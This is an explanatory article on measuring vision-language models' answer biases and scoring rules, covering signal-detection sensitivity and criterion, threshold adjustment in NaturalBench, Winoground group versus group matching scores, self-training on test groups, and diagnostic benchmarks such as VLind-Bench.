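The function *z* uses a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *z*(*p*) is the point with a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. In spreadsheets, the function is called NORM.S.INV.

The formulas follow from placing the point halfway between the two centres at zero, so the centres are at *d′*/2 and −*d′*/2. *H* and *F* are the shares of the two curves above the cut-off *c*, so *z*(*H*) = *d′*/2 − *c* and *z*(*F*) = −*d′*/2 − *c*. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves *d′*, and adding them leaves −2*c*.

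For LLaVA-1.5-7B, *z*(95.9%) is 1.74 and *z*(75.5%) is 0.69. Its sensitivity is therefore 1.74 − 0.69 = 1.05, and its criterion is −(1.74 + 0.69)/2 = −1.21. The table compares it with three invented models, each with 80% accuracy. The last column shows the accuracy each model would have on a balanced set if its cut-off moved to the halfway point. This accuracy equals the share of a standard bell curve below *d′*/2.

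| Model | *H* | *F* | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* | Accuracy with *c* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "yes" | 95% | 35% | 80% | 2.03 | −0.63 | 84.5% |
| Leans towards "no" | 65% | 5% | 80% | 2.03 | +0.63 | 84.5% |
| No lean | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.9% | 75.5% | 60.2% | 1.05 | −1.21 | 70.0% |

The two models that favor one answer are better at telling "yes" items from "no" items than the model that doesn't, although all three have the same accuracy. LLaVA-1.5-7B both favors one answer and has trouble telling the items apart. Removing its bias would raise its accuracy by about 10 points, but it would still get 30% of the questions wrong.

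When a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, *z* is infinite. The log-linear correction avoids this by adding 0.5 to each of the hit and false-alarm counts, and 1 to each of the "yes" and "no" item counts. A model that says "yes" to all 30 items of each kind has hit and false-alarm rates of 30.5/31, or 98.4%, a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of −2.14. With 1,500 items of each kind, as in one version of POPE, the same behaviour gives a *c* of −3.40. Extreme values of *c* are therefore comparable only between tests of the same size. The tester should apply the correction to every model, including those without extreme rates.

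*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in Bio-VQA, a large benchmark about living things. One part shows a model two wildlife photographs side by side and asks whether they show the same individual. The pairs come from five catalogues of animals such as whale sharks and leopards, and "yes" is the correct answer for half of them. The researchers tested 18 open models with 3.75 to 38.4 billion parameters.

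When the pairs were chosen without regard to appearance, sensitivity was low, with an average *d′* of about 0.4. Ranking models by *d′* sometimes gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Qwen3-VL-30B was right 60.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-3B 55.9%, but the smaller model had the higher *d′*, at 0.655 against 0.518. With a cut-off that favoured neither answer, the smaller model would have been right about 63% of the time and the larger one about 60%.

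In the hard condition, photographs of different animals looked as alike as possible, and photographs of the same animal looked as different as possible. Seventeen of the 18 models had a negative *d′*, between −0.09 and −0.93, so they answered "same" more often when the animals were different. A default "yes" can't explain this, because answering "yes" to everything gives a *d′* of zero. The models were responding to overall resemblance, which was misleading here. MegaDescriptor, a specialist model for recognising individual animals, failed in the same way on Grevy's zebras, with a *d′* of −0.97.

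The criterion was negative for 17 of the 18 models, and became more negative as the pairs got harder. Rayeed and colleagues conclude that models answer "yes" more often as the task gets harder. This doesn't necessarily mean that a model lowers its cut-off, because *c* can also change when the questions do. Between the random and adversarial versions of POPE, InstructBLIP's hit rate stayed at about 93%, since the "yes" questions are the same, but its false-alarm rate rose from 16.5% to 44.6%. Its *d′* fell from 2.52 to 1.64 and its *c* from −0.29 to −0.68. The cut-off may have stayed where it was while the harder "no" questions moved the halfway point further above it. A criterion therefore describes a model on a particular set of questions, so comparisons between models should use the same set.

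The method also assumes that a model's lean toward "yes" or "no" is the same for every question. If the model says "yes" more readily to some wordings than to others, the variation widens both curves and lowers *d′*, even if the model ranks the two images correctly for each question. Detecting this requires the model's answer probabilities.

### Moving the cut-off

A model can say "yes" to both images in a pair and still rank them correctly, as in the mug example with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.60. A cut-off between those probabilities would make both answers right.

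*NaturalBench* measures how often this happens. It takes the probability of one answer minus that of the other, and moves the cut-off for each question until the model gives different answers for the two images. For image accuracy, it does the same with the two questions about an image. For group accuracy, it moves the cut-off until two of the four combinations get one answer and two get the other. Most of the scores rise steeply:

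| Model | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 38.6% → 86.2% | 43.5% → 78.6% | 14.4% → 49.7% |
| InternVL2-26B | 55.7% → 92.2% | 58.5% → 87.2% | 28.2% → 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 94.0% | 67.0% → 90.5% | 40.5% → 75.6% |
| Chance | 25% → 50% | 25% → 50% | 6.25% → 16.7% |

(The original scores differ slightly from those in NaturalBench's main results because they come from answer probabilities instead of written replies.)

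Part of the rise comes from the higher chance levels. When the two answers must differ, there are only two possibilities, so a guess is right half the time. In a group, there are six ways to choose which two combinations get the first answer, and only one is right.

Part of the gain could be luck. If a model had no information about the pairs it originally failed, at most half of them would become right by chance. The pairs it passed would stay right because their images were already in the right order. LLaVA-1.5's question accuracy would then rise from 38.6% to at most 69.3%, and GPT-4o's from 65.0% to at most 82.5%. The actual scores are 86.2% and 94.0%, which means LLaVA-1.5 ranked the images correctly in 78% of the pairs it had failed, and GPT-4o in 83%. The images therefore affected the models' probabilities in many pairs where the answers didn't change.

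After the adjustment, question accuracy is higher than image accuracy, the reverse of the usual order. Comparing two images for the same question cancels any bias toward one answer caused by the question's wording. The larger gain in question accuracy suggests that much of the models' bias depends on the question, so a single cut-off for the whole benchmark would correct only part of it.

These scores measure what information the model has, not how well it answers. The adjustment depends on knowing that the two right answers differ, which *NaturalBench* acknowledges "violates the original task" of answering one question about one image. Someone who asks about a single photograph has no second one to compare, so a correction that would work in ordinary use has to come from other data. The tester can choose one cut-off on a separate set of questions, apply it unchanged to the benchmark, and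 report the result beside the original score. The chance levels then stay at 25% and 6.25%.

### Agreement, the word "yes" or the first option

A model with a low cut-off for "yes" may tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, to produce the word "yes", or to pick the option printed first. All three tendencies lead to "yes" when a question ends "Answer yes or no", but changing the form of the question separates them. The table shows how models that ignore the image would answer four versions of a question about the mug and the grass. The last row is for a model that answers according to what is usually true.

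| What the model prefers | "Is the grass inside the mug? Answer yes or no." | "Is the grass outside the mug? Answer yes or no." | "Is the grass inside the mug? Answer no or yes." | "The grass is inside the mug. Answer A (wrong) or B (right)." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | yes | yes | yes | B |
| The word "yes" | yes | yes | yes | no preference |
| The option printed first | yes | yes | no | A |
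| The usual arrangement (grass outside mugs) | no | yes | no | A |

Reversing the question's wording, as in Wu and Latecki's test, helps distinguish a model that prefers one reply from a model that prefers one conclusion. Swapping the printed order of the answers reveals a preference for position, and replacing "yes" and "no" with letters separates a tendency to agree from a preference for the word "yes". Each letter must stand for each answer equally often, because a model may prefer "A" wherever it appears. A full test with letters therefore has eight forms, which combine two wordings, two ways of assigning the letters and two printed orders.

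In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran such a test on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, with about 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas. The questions were text-only, so the study shows how to run the test but not which answer the same models prefer when answering questions about images.

The yes-or-no part of the test starts with a measure of lean. Adapted to the mug question, it is

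lean = *P*("yes" to "inside") + *P*("yes" to "outside") − 1

The lean is 0 for a model whose two answers are consistent, +1 for one that always answers "yes" and −1 for one that always answers "no". The tester calculates it once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first. The average of the two values is the preference for the word "yes", and half their difference is the preference for the first option. With "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a lean of −0.91, made up of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for position, so it favoured "no" and whichever option came last.

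The average can still hide a tendency to agree, because "yes" is both a word and a sign of agreement. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-Luna had an average close to zero (−0.03), but when letters replaced the words, its pull towards the affirmative answer was +0.42, the largest in the study. A tester who only reversed the wording and swapped the order would have concluded that it had almost no bias.

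Language models don't all lean towards "yes". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found a lean towards the word "no" in English, but no clear pattern in German or Polish. When a yes-or-no question replaced neutral options, GPT-4o's use of the equivalent of "no" fell by 24% in German and rose by 21% in Polish. The study used legal texts, again without images. Its prompts always printed "yes" before "no", so its English result could partly be a preference for the last option. In Huang's yes-or-no test, every sizable position effect in the Claude models was towards the last option, while both Gemini models leaned towards the first. Huang also cites a 2025 study by Du and colleagues on a slight preference for "yes".

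Reasoning changes these preferences, but not always in the same way. It moved Sonnet 4.5's lean 0.70 closer to zero. At the highest reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 lost its preference for position but kept its preference for a word. The setting alone doesn't show how much a model reasoned. At low effort, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99.1% of calls. Testers should report both the setting and the amount of reasoning.

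Another way to avoid these preferences is to let the model answer in its own words. Huang asked for a free-text decision and had other models classify it. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. With images, the tester can ask "Where is the grass?" and check whether the reply matches the yes-or-no answer. Li and colleagues similarly compared POPE answers with captions. When asked directly, MiniGPT-4 said "yes" to 961 of the 1,034 objects it mentioned in its captions. This check works best for models that sometimes say "no", since a model that always says "yes" would match its captions on every object they mention.

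### Weak handling of "not"

Reversing a question by adding "not" introduces another problem, because many models handle negation badly. If the grass is inside the mug, a model that overlooks "not" will say "yes" to both "Is the grass inside the mug?" and "Is the grass not inside the mug?" The model has seen the scene correctly and misread the second question, but its answers look like a preference for "yes".

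*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows that negation causes errors even when "yes" isn't an option. GPT-4o negated 7,379 questions from existing benchmarks, changing "Who wrote this book?" to "Who did not write this book?", for example, with two names to choose from. The 20 models tested averaged 29.7 percentage points lower on the negated questions than on the originals. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%, while people scored 89% on a sample of 100 negated questions.

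If Qwen2-VL-72B always ignored "not", it would get a negated question right only when it got the original wrong, and would score 7.8% on the negated questions. Its actual score is what it would get if it ignored "not" in about 23% of them and answered the rest as accurately as the originals. In some model families, scores on negated questions fell with model size before rising again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because larger models that still ignored "not" got more of the original questions right, and therefore more of the negated ones wrong.

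Models that match images to captions have the same weakness, although they never answer "yes" or "no". In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues introduced NegBench, which includes a four-choice caption test. On photographs from the VOC2007 collection, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right caption stated what was in the image, but only 3% when it stated what was absent. Guessing would score 25%. The models often chose captions that negated a visible object, such as "This image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog, apparently because the caption named the object. Alhamoud and colleagues call this "affirmation bias", but the term refers to treating "a dog" and "no dog" as nearly the same, not to a tendency to agree.

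A preference for "yes" and a failure to process "not" produce different results when a tester asks both the plain and the negated question about both images in a pair. A model that defaults to "yes" gives that answer for both images, so both questions produce same-answer pairs. A model that sees the difference but ignores "not" gets the plain question right for both images and the negated one wrong for both, which makes a reversed pair. The tester can keep negation out of a test for a preferred answer by reversing questions with opposites, such as "inside" and "outside" or "same" and "different".

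## Whether paired scoring is too strict

A model can fail a two-by-two group because one of its four match scores is slightly too high or too low. In October 2025, Zhu and colleagues argued that the group score therefore underestimates models, and proposed the more lenient group matching score. On Winoground, GPT-4.1 has a group score of 69.75% and a group matching score of 91.38%, which they compare with a human score of 85.50%. They are right that the group score can miss information in a model's match scores. But much of the increase comes from the group matching score's higher chance level, and the comparison with people is between a model's group matching score and a human group score.

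### Four comparisons or one

As before, let A and B be the match scores of the two correct combinations, and x and y those of the two wrong ones. The group score requires A > x, A > y, B > x and B > y. The group matching score requires only that the correct combinations have the higher total:

A + B > x + y

These invented match scores fail the first test and pass the second:

| | "a mug in some grass" | "some grass in a mug" |
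|---|---|---|
| Mug surrounded by grass | **0.90** | 0.45 |
| Grass inside a mug | 0.60 | **0.30** |

The correct combinations, in bold, add up to 1.20 and the wrong ones to 1.05, so the group passes on matching. It fails the group score because the second correct combination has the lowest score of the four, so the model prefers "a mug in some grass" for both images and the first image for both captions. If the model answered "yes" above 0.5, it would accept the first caption and reject the second for both images, getting half of its answers right but neither question right on both images.

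The model's scores do shift in the right direction between the two images, though. The model scores "a mug in some grass" 0.45 higher than the other caption for the first image, but only 0.30 higher for the second. The group matching score gives credit because the margin is larger for the image that the caption describes, even though the model picks the wrong caption for the other image.

With three images and three captions, the group score requires 12 correct comparisons, and the matching score requires the correct matching to beat five others. With one image and several captions, the two scores are identical, so the objection doesn't apply to benchmarks such as SugarCrepe.

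### Correcting for chance

Two images and two captions can match one to one in only two ways, so a model with random match scores passes half the groups on matching, compared with one in six under the group score. A simple correction puts both scores on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect:

corrected score = (score − chance)/(1 − chance)

The table applies the correction to the Winoground results that Zhu and colleagues report. For GPT-4.1's group score, the correction gives (0.6975 − 0.1667)/0.8333, or 64%. SmolVLM-256M is a very small answering model.

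| Model | Group score | Group matching score | Group score, corrected | Group matching score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 91.38% | 64% | 83% |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00% | 69.50% | −4% | 39% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | 67.00% | −8% | 34% |
| SmolVLM-256M | 7.25% | 61.75% | −11% | 24% |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | 60.00% | −11% | 20% |

After correction for guessing, SigLIP-B16's jump from 10.25% to 67% is a rise from slightly below chance to about a third of the way between chance and a perfect score. The uncorrected 67% makes the model look more competent than that.

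Chance doesn't explain the whole increase. Every group that passes under the group score also passes under matching, so the increase comes entirely from groups that a model had failed. If SigLIP-B16 had no information about those groups, it would match at most half of them correctly and score no higher than about 55% on matching. For GPT-4.1, the limit would be about 85%. Both models scored higher, so they had some information about the failed groups that the group score didn't capture.

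### The comparison with people

The human group score of 85.50% comes from crowd workers who judged one image and one caption at a time, without knowing which ones belonged together. Thrush and colleagues expected people to score substantially higher if they saw both images and both captions at once, and they put the upper limit for experts at 100%.

GPT-4.1's matching score therefore comes from a more lenient test than the human group score it is compared with. Correcting for chance removes nearly all of the model's lead, leaving the human group score at 82.6% and GPT-4.1's matching score at 82.8%.

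The published human scores also let us calculate a minimum for the crowd's group matching score. A group that passes the text score has A > x and B > y, so A + B > x + y. A group that passes the image score has A > y and B > x, which gives the same result. A group that passes either score therefore also passes on matching. The crowd passed the text score in 89.50% of groups, the image score in 88.50% and both in 85.50%, so it passed at least one in 89.50 + 88.50 − 85.50 = 92.50% of groups. Its group matching score would have been at least that high.

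This is about one point above GPT-4.1's 91.38%. The gap is too small to show that people are better, but the result does not support the claim that GPT-4.1 surpassed human performance. One of the groups the crowd would have gained is the one with the magnifying glass, which it failed because of a tie on one caption. The workers preferred the right image for the other caption, so the correct combinations had the higher total.

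### Turning one score into the other

Zhu and colleagues also argue that a model can convert its matching score into an equally high group score. They call the method SimpleMatch, and it has two steps:

1. For each group, find the matching with the higher total.
2. Train the model on those matchings until it scores each chosen combination above the others in its group.

If the chosen matching is correct, the model passes the group score after this training. If it is wrong, the model gets all four comparisons wrong. The method doesn't use the right answers. The published figures of 67% and 91.38% are group matching scores, and Zhu and colleagues say this extra training could always convert them into group scores.

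The conversion adds no information about the images. A tester could get the same result without training, by replacing the scores in the chosen matching with 1 and the others with 0. As Zhu and colleagues point out, this would also raise a random guesser's expected group score from 1/6 to 1/2, so a higher score after the conversion doesn't by itself show that a model had a hidden ability.

In the draft they submitted for review, Zhu and colleagues wrote that there was "nothing wrong" with using the group score, and that the conversion was an "arbitrage opportunity". In the published version, they dropped both phrases and wrote that the group score "imposes unnecessary constraints". "Arbitrage opportunity" describes the conversion better, because the conversion takes advantage of the difference between two scoring rules.

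### Training on the test groups

Test-Time Matching, the second method in the paper, goes further and changes what the model can do. It repeats these steps for several rounds, usually ten:

1. The model picks the matching with the higher total in each group.
2. The software keeps only the groups where the winning total leads by more than a set margin. In the first round, this is typically 15% to 30% of the groups.
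3. The model trains on the kept matchings as if they were correct.
4. The margin shrinks, so the next round includes more groups. By the end, it covers over 90% of them.

Starting with the clearest cases matters because the model also learns its own wrong matchings. On Winoground, SigLIP-B16 rose from 67.0% to 72.5% with a shrinking margin and to 70.1% with a fixed one. When the first round included every group, the model learned all of its wrong matchings and stayed at 67.0%.

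Self-training also helps where changing the score can't. In part of WhatsUp, a benchmark of object positions, a model chooses among four captions for one image, so chance is 25% under either score. Self-training raised a CLIP model's accuracy there from 30.58% to 56.80%.

But these results describe the model after it has trained on the test, not the original model. The difference is clearest in a version of WhatsUp with two-by-two groups that contrast left and right. The CLIP model had a group score of 0% and a group matching score of 40.78%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. After self-training, it reached 95.87%. Since every group has the same contrast, a few correct early matchings could teach the model a rule that works for all the others. If those matchings had been wrong, the same process could have taught it the opposite rule.

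The right answers may also have influenced the settings. Zhu and colleagues say they used starting margins outside their usual range when these performed better, including on the two-by-two versions of WhatsUp. Anyone who uses the method should choose the margin on separate data.

One of the paper's main results is that SigLIP-B16 with self-training beats GPT-4.1 on MMVP-VLM, 89.44% to 88.52%. That lead is about one group out of 135. GPT-4.1 had no self-training, so the result doesn't show which model is better under equal conditions.

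### Knowing which items belong together

The group matching score gives a model the benefit of two facts that a user may not have: which two images and two captions form a group, and that each caption fits exactly one of the images. In the example above, the model scores the correct caption for the first image so far above the other that this also determines the match for the second image, where the wrong caption scores higher.

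Matching works only if each caption fits exactly one image. If both photographs showed a mug surrounded by grass, a matching rule would still have to assign "some grass in a mug" to one of them, though it would fit neither. To test how much a system depends on this assumption, a builder can include groups in which one caption fits both images or neither.

The group score also uses some knowledge of the group, because it compares each caption with only one alternative. But a strong score for one image can't make up for a wrong choice on the other. The threshold adjustment in *NaturalBench* relies on similar knowledge, since it forces a model to divide its answers evenly.

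Zhu and colleagues tested matching without the groups by pooling all of a benchmark's images and captions and finding the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. On Winoground, SigLIP-B16 matched 44.38% of images correctly this way, compared with a group matching score of 67.00%. The corresponding figures were 39.63% and 81.48% on MMVP-VLM, and 88.00% for both on ColorSwap, whose captions swap the colours of objects.

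The drop on the first two isn't an exact measure of how much knowing the groups helps, because each Winoground image now has 800 candidate captions instead of two. With that many candidates, 44.38% is a good result. Zhu and colleagues compare it with the original group score of 10.25%, but the first figure counts single images and the second counts whole groups. The pooled test still assumes that each caption belongs to only one image.

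### Removing what two captions share

Matching models usually have a much lower image score than text score on Winoground. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, traced much of this gap to a bias toward one of the two images, regardless of the caption.

They studied CLIP and SigLIP, which compare an image vector **i** with caption vectors **t₁** and **t₂**, all of length 1. Let **m** be the average of the two caption vectors and **d** half their difference, (**t₁** − **t₂**)/2. The match scores are then

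**i** · **t₁** = **i** · **m** + **i** · **d**

**i** · **t₂** = **i** · **m** − **i** · **d**

The first term is the same for both captions. It measures how close the image is to what the captions share, such as mugs and grass. It can't affect which caption scores higher for a given image, but it can make one image score higher than the other on both captions.

Anudeep and Poddar removed the part of each image vector that points along **m**. Because **t₁** and **t₂** have the same length, **m** and **d** are at right angles, so this leaves **i** · **d** unchanged. Subtracting each image's average score has nearly the same effect. (The full method also rescales the image vectors to length 1, which changed the image score by at most half a point.) Here is the subtraction applied to the scores from the earlier mug example, which passed the text score but failed the image score:

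| | "a mug in some grass" | "some grass in a mug" |
|---|---|---|
| Mug surrounded by grass | **0.55 → +0.075** | 0.40 → −0.075 |
| Grass inside a mug | 0.60 → −0.10 | **0.80 → +0.10** |

Each image still scores higher with the same caption as before, but now each caption also scores higher with the right image, so the group passes. This happens whenever both images score higher with their own captions, because the removal makes the scores of the correct combinations positive and those of the wrong ones negative. The group score after the removal therefore equals the original text score.

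CLIP ViT-B/32's group score rose from 9.0% to 31.0%, equal to its text score, and its image score rose from 11.25% to 64.5%. The group scores of the five CLIP and SigLIP models in the study rose by 21 to 27 points on Winoground and by 24 to 33 on ColorSwap.

CLIP ViT-B/32 failed the image score in 355 of the 400 groups. In 213 of these, or 60%, the correct matching had the higher total, and the group failed only because the model's preference for one image was stronger than its preference for the correct matching. In the other 142, the wrong matching had the higher total. Some of the 213 are luck, since a model with no information could give the correct matching the higher total in up to half of its failures. But a model with a low image score may still have extracted something relevant from the images.

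The same analysis shows how the different scores are related. Anudeep and Poddar split the four match scores into an overall average and three other parts:

- matching signal = (A + B − x − y)/4
- image lean = (A + x − y − B)/4, the preference for one image with both captions
- caption lean = (A + y − x − B)/4, the preference for one caption with both images

A group passes the matching score if its signal is above zero. It passes the image score if the signal is larger than the absolute value of the image lean, and the text score if the signal is larger than the absolute value of the caption lean. The group score requires passing both the image and text scores. In the example at the start of this section, the signal is 0.0375, the image lean is 0.1125 and the caption lean is 0.1875, so the group passes only the matching score.

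Each more lenient measure thus ignores one more kind of preference, and its chance level rises accordingly. These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/32:

| Measure | Preferences ignored | Score | Chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group score | None | 9.0% | 16.7% | −9% |
| Group score after removing the mean (equal to the text score) | For one image | 31.0% | 25% | 8% |
| Group matching score | For one image and for one caption | 64.5% | 50% | 29% |

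CLIP's preference for one image explains why it scores below chance, but removing that preference raises its score only slightly above chance. The larger CLIP ViT-L/14 has a new group score of 28.25%, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 33%, so it may still be performing no better than chance.

For SigLIP-B16, Anudeep and Poddar found the same group score as Zhu and colleagues, 10.25%, and a nearly identical group matching score, 67.25%. The text score was 33.00%. About 23 points of the 57-point difference between the group and matching scores therefore come from groups in which the model chooses the right caption for each image but prefers the same image for both captions. The other 34 points come from groups in which it prefers the same caption for both images, so it has the wrong caption for one of them. The case that the group score is too strict is stronger for the first kind of group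 than for the second.

### A correction that needs both captions

Removing the mean works only with the two captions the model has to choose between. When Anudeep and Poddar used the mean of an unrelated pair of captions instead, CLIP ViT-B/32's group score fell from 9.0% to 7.0% and its text score from 31.0% to 24.0%. A prompt that listed the nouns in the caption gave an only slightly higher group score of 7.25%.

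Another estimate of the shared content used the captions closest to each image, retrieved from a collection. Using two retrieved captions raised the group score to 14.5%, but the gain shrank with more captions, and with 16 the score was 8.75%, slightly below the original. The collection contained Winoground's own captions, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. Corrections that treat every group alike gained at most 0.75 points.

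So the match scores contain the information, but neither method can use it when the alternatives are unknown. Removing the mean is most useful for diagnosing a benchmark result. If a new training method raises the group score but not the text score, it has made scores more comparable across images without improving the model's choice of captions.

### Matching the score to the use

Whether the group score is too strict depends on what the user already knows:

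| What the user has | What the user needs | Suitable score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two images and two captions that match one to one | The right matching | Group matching score | 50% |
| One image and two possible captions | The right caption | Text score, which requires this for both images | 25% |
| One caption and two possible images | The right image | Image score, which requires this for both captions | 25% |
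| One image and one yes-or-no question | The right answer | Question accuracy, or group accuracy for two questions | 25% or 6.25% |

The group score is too strict when captions and images are known to match one to one. Suppose a museum has lost track of which label belongs to which painting. Each label has one painting, and a system that uses this fact will make fewer mistakes. The group score suits a system that has to choose captions for images and images for captions without knowing that they match one to one.

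Someone who asks an answering model whether a photograph shows a mug in some grass is in the last situation. If the mug isn't in the grass, "yes" is wrong, even if the model would have been slightly more confident in that answer for another image. For this use, paired scoring with the model's own answers is not too strict, and a high group matching score is weak evidence of how often the model will be right.

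Builders of two-by-two benchmarks for matching models can calculate the text, image, group and group-matching scores from the same four numbers, and should publish all four scores with their chance levels. They should put results from models trained on the test groups in a separate column.

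## Working out why a model failed a pair

Suppose that a model says "yes, there is a mug in some grass" for both photographs, and that the tester has already ruled out a default "yes" and a failure caused by the scoring rule. Five explanations remain:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The item is faulty | Show each image with its question to new people, one at a time | People disagree or choose the wrong answer |
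| The detail is too small to see | Enlarge the relevant part of the image | The model's answer becomes right |
| The model lacks a fact it needs | Ask for the fact in words, without the image | The model doesn't know it |
| A prior belief overrides the image | Compare ordinary, altered and unfamiliar versions of the scene | The model fails only on the altered version and gives the usual answer |
| The model fails to combine what it has | Ask for each relevant fact separately, using the same image | Every fact is right, but the answer to the full question is wrong |

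Any of these tests can mislead if used alone. For example, cropping an image enlarges a detail but also removes the background, which may have prompted the usual answer.

### An audit of Winoground

A model may fail a Winoground group for reasons other than being unable to tell how words combine, even though the group's captions differ only in word order. Diwan and colleagues went through all 400 groups to see what else a model needs in order to pass. One researcher tagged the groups, and the others checked the tags and discussed disagreements. Five of the six tags mark an extra difficulty, while NonCompositional marks groups that may be easier.

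| Tag | Groups | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| NonCompositional | 30 | Reordering gives words a different meaning, as in "banana split" |
| AmbiguouslyCorrect | 46 | A caption fits both images, or neither quite, unless one compares them side by side |
| VisuallyDifficult | 38 | The deciding detail is small, blurred or in the background |
| UnusualImage | 56 | An image is unrealistic or very unusual |
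| UnusualText | 50 | A caption is awkward or ungrammatical, such as "the water rests below the sail" |
| ComplexReasoning | 78 | The answer needs outside knowledge or several steps, such as knowing that lizards are cold-blooded |
| No tag | 171 | A direct test of how words combine |

Some groups have several tags, so the numbers add up to more than 400. A score near 50% on the 171 untagged groups has a margin of error of about ±7.5 points.

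The audit covered CLIP, LXMERT and UNITER, three models released between 2019 and 2021. All three still did poorly on the untagged groups, so the extra difficulties don't explain all their failures. CLIP beat chance on all three scores (text, image and group) only in the NonCompositional groups, where a model can pass without working out how the same words combine in two ways.

CLIP's image and group scores were both 0% on the 38 VisuallyDifficult groups. Random match scores would pass about six of these groups on the group score. CLIP could score zero by preferring one image in each group regardless of the caption, even if it detected the deciding detail. Enlarging that detail would help show whether CLIP detected it.

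Diwan and colleagues then gave the models an easier task. They pooled Winoground's 800 images and 800 captions and checked whether the right match was among a model's top choices. The table shows the results for finding an image from its caption:

| Model | Right image ranked first | In the top 2 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32.9% | 54.4% | 81.3% |
| UNITER | 20.1% | 31.4% | 55.3% |
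| LXMERT | 5.9% | 10.1% | 26.5% |

A model can get the right image into its top two without distinguishing it from its partner, since it can rank both above the rest. CLIP often ranked the right image near the top, so its difficulty was more in choosing between the two. LXMERT usually couldn't find even the right pair, so its failures can't come from word order alone. This difference wasn't visible in the three models' Winoground scores, which were similarly low.

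The models might also have had the necessary information but needed training to use it. To test this, the researchers trained small networks, called probes, on the internal vectors of LXMERT and UNITER for 300 groups, and tested them on the other 100. Each probe had to pick the better of two image-caption combinations, so chance was 50%. Over 11 runs, accuracy ranged from 48.5% to 54.5% for LXMERT and from 52.2% to 59.5% for UNITER. Control probes, trained and tested with half the groups' labels reversed, reached up to 58.5%. These results are only weak evidence that the information was missing, because 300 groups is a small training set and a different probe might have found it.

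The last experiment tested whether the captions were too similar for the models to tell apart. Software reworded each caption in up to nine ways, turning "a human viewing a cat on a screen" into "a person who looks at a cat on a screen", for example. In LXMERT and UNITER, a linear boundary separated the vectors for all versions of one caption from those for all versions of the other in 81.3% and 84.7% of cases. Shuffling the versions between the two sets reduced these figures to 10.9% and 19.0%. CLIP's vectors separated this way in only 3.5% of cases, but a more flexible probe beat chance by about 10 points.

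Including the reworded captions in the match scores raised the group score only slightly, from 2.75% to 3.25% for LXMERT, from 7.25% to 8.25% for UNITER and from 9.50% to 9.75% for CLIP. These gains may be overstated, because the researchers chose how much weight to give the reworded captions by looking at the effect on the Winoground group score.

Diwan and colleagues conclude that the main problem is probably combining image and text, not understanding the captions. Their evidence supports the claim about captions better than the claim about combining, because they ran no equivalent experiments on the images. The models may have failed to detect the difference between the photographs.

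Later results on Winoground also narrow the conclusion. CLIP's bias toward one image in a pair explains part of its failure, and GPT-4.1's much higher group score shows that newer models avoid much of what made the early ones fail.

### Testing simpler abilities first

An audit can find likely causes across a benchmark, but it doesn't show which one affected a particular model on a particular item. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *VLind-Bench*, addressed this by testing each model's simpler abilities before its reliance on the image. One of their items has an altered picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. The model judges two statements at each of four stages, and passes only if it accepts the true one and rejects the false one:

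1. **Knowledge:** The model gets an ordinary picture and judges by common sense whether the statue holds a torch (true) or a sword (false).
2. **Perception:** It gets the altered picture and judges whether the Statue of Liberty (true) and an umbrella (false) are there.
3. **Contradicting common sense:** It gets the altered picture with a sentence stating that the statue holds a sword instead of a torch. It then judges the torch and sword statements by that sentence.
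4. **Relying on the image:** It judges the same two statements from the altered picture alone.

The benchmark has 302 sets of statements and 2,576 images. The main score for the last stage counts only items on which the model passed the other three stages, so a failure there is more likely to mean that the model relied on prior knowledge of the statue instead of the picture.

| Model | Knowledge | Perception | Contradicting common sense | Last stage, after passing the others | Last stage, all items |
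|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 89.8% | 89.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | 94.4% | 95.7% | 76.1% | 58.6% | 46.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 59.9% | 92.1% | 40.9% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 58.6% | 73.5% | 28.2% | 14.6% | 21.0% |

LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B look equally bad when all items are counted. When each model is scored only on the items where it passed the earlier stages, LLaVA does almost three times as well as InstructBLIP, so more of LLaVA's failures had other causes. The comparison is rough because the two models passed the earlier stages on different items.

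The perception stage checks whether the model recognises the statue, but not whether it can see the sword. A model that misses the sword can therefore pass the first three stages, and its failure on the last one will look like reliance on prior knowledge. Builders could test for this by cropping the picture to the object in the statue's hand and asking the model what it is.

### Answering from memory

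Despite GPT-4o's 89.4%, strong models may still let prior beliefs override an image when the change is less conspicuous than a sword in place of a torch. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made subtler changes, such as a fifth leg on a puma or a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo, and mostly asked models to count. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on seven kinds of image.

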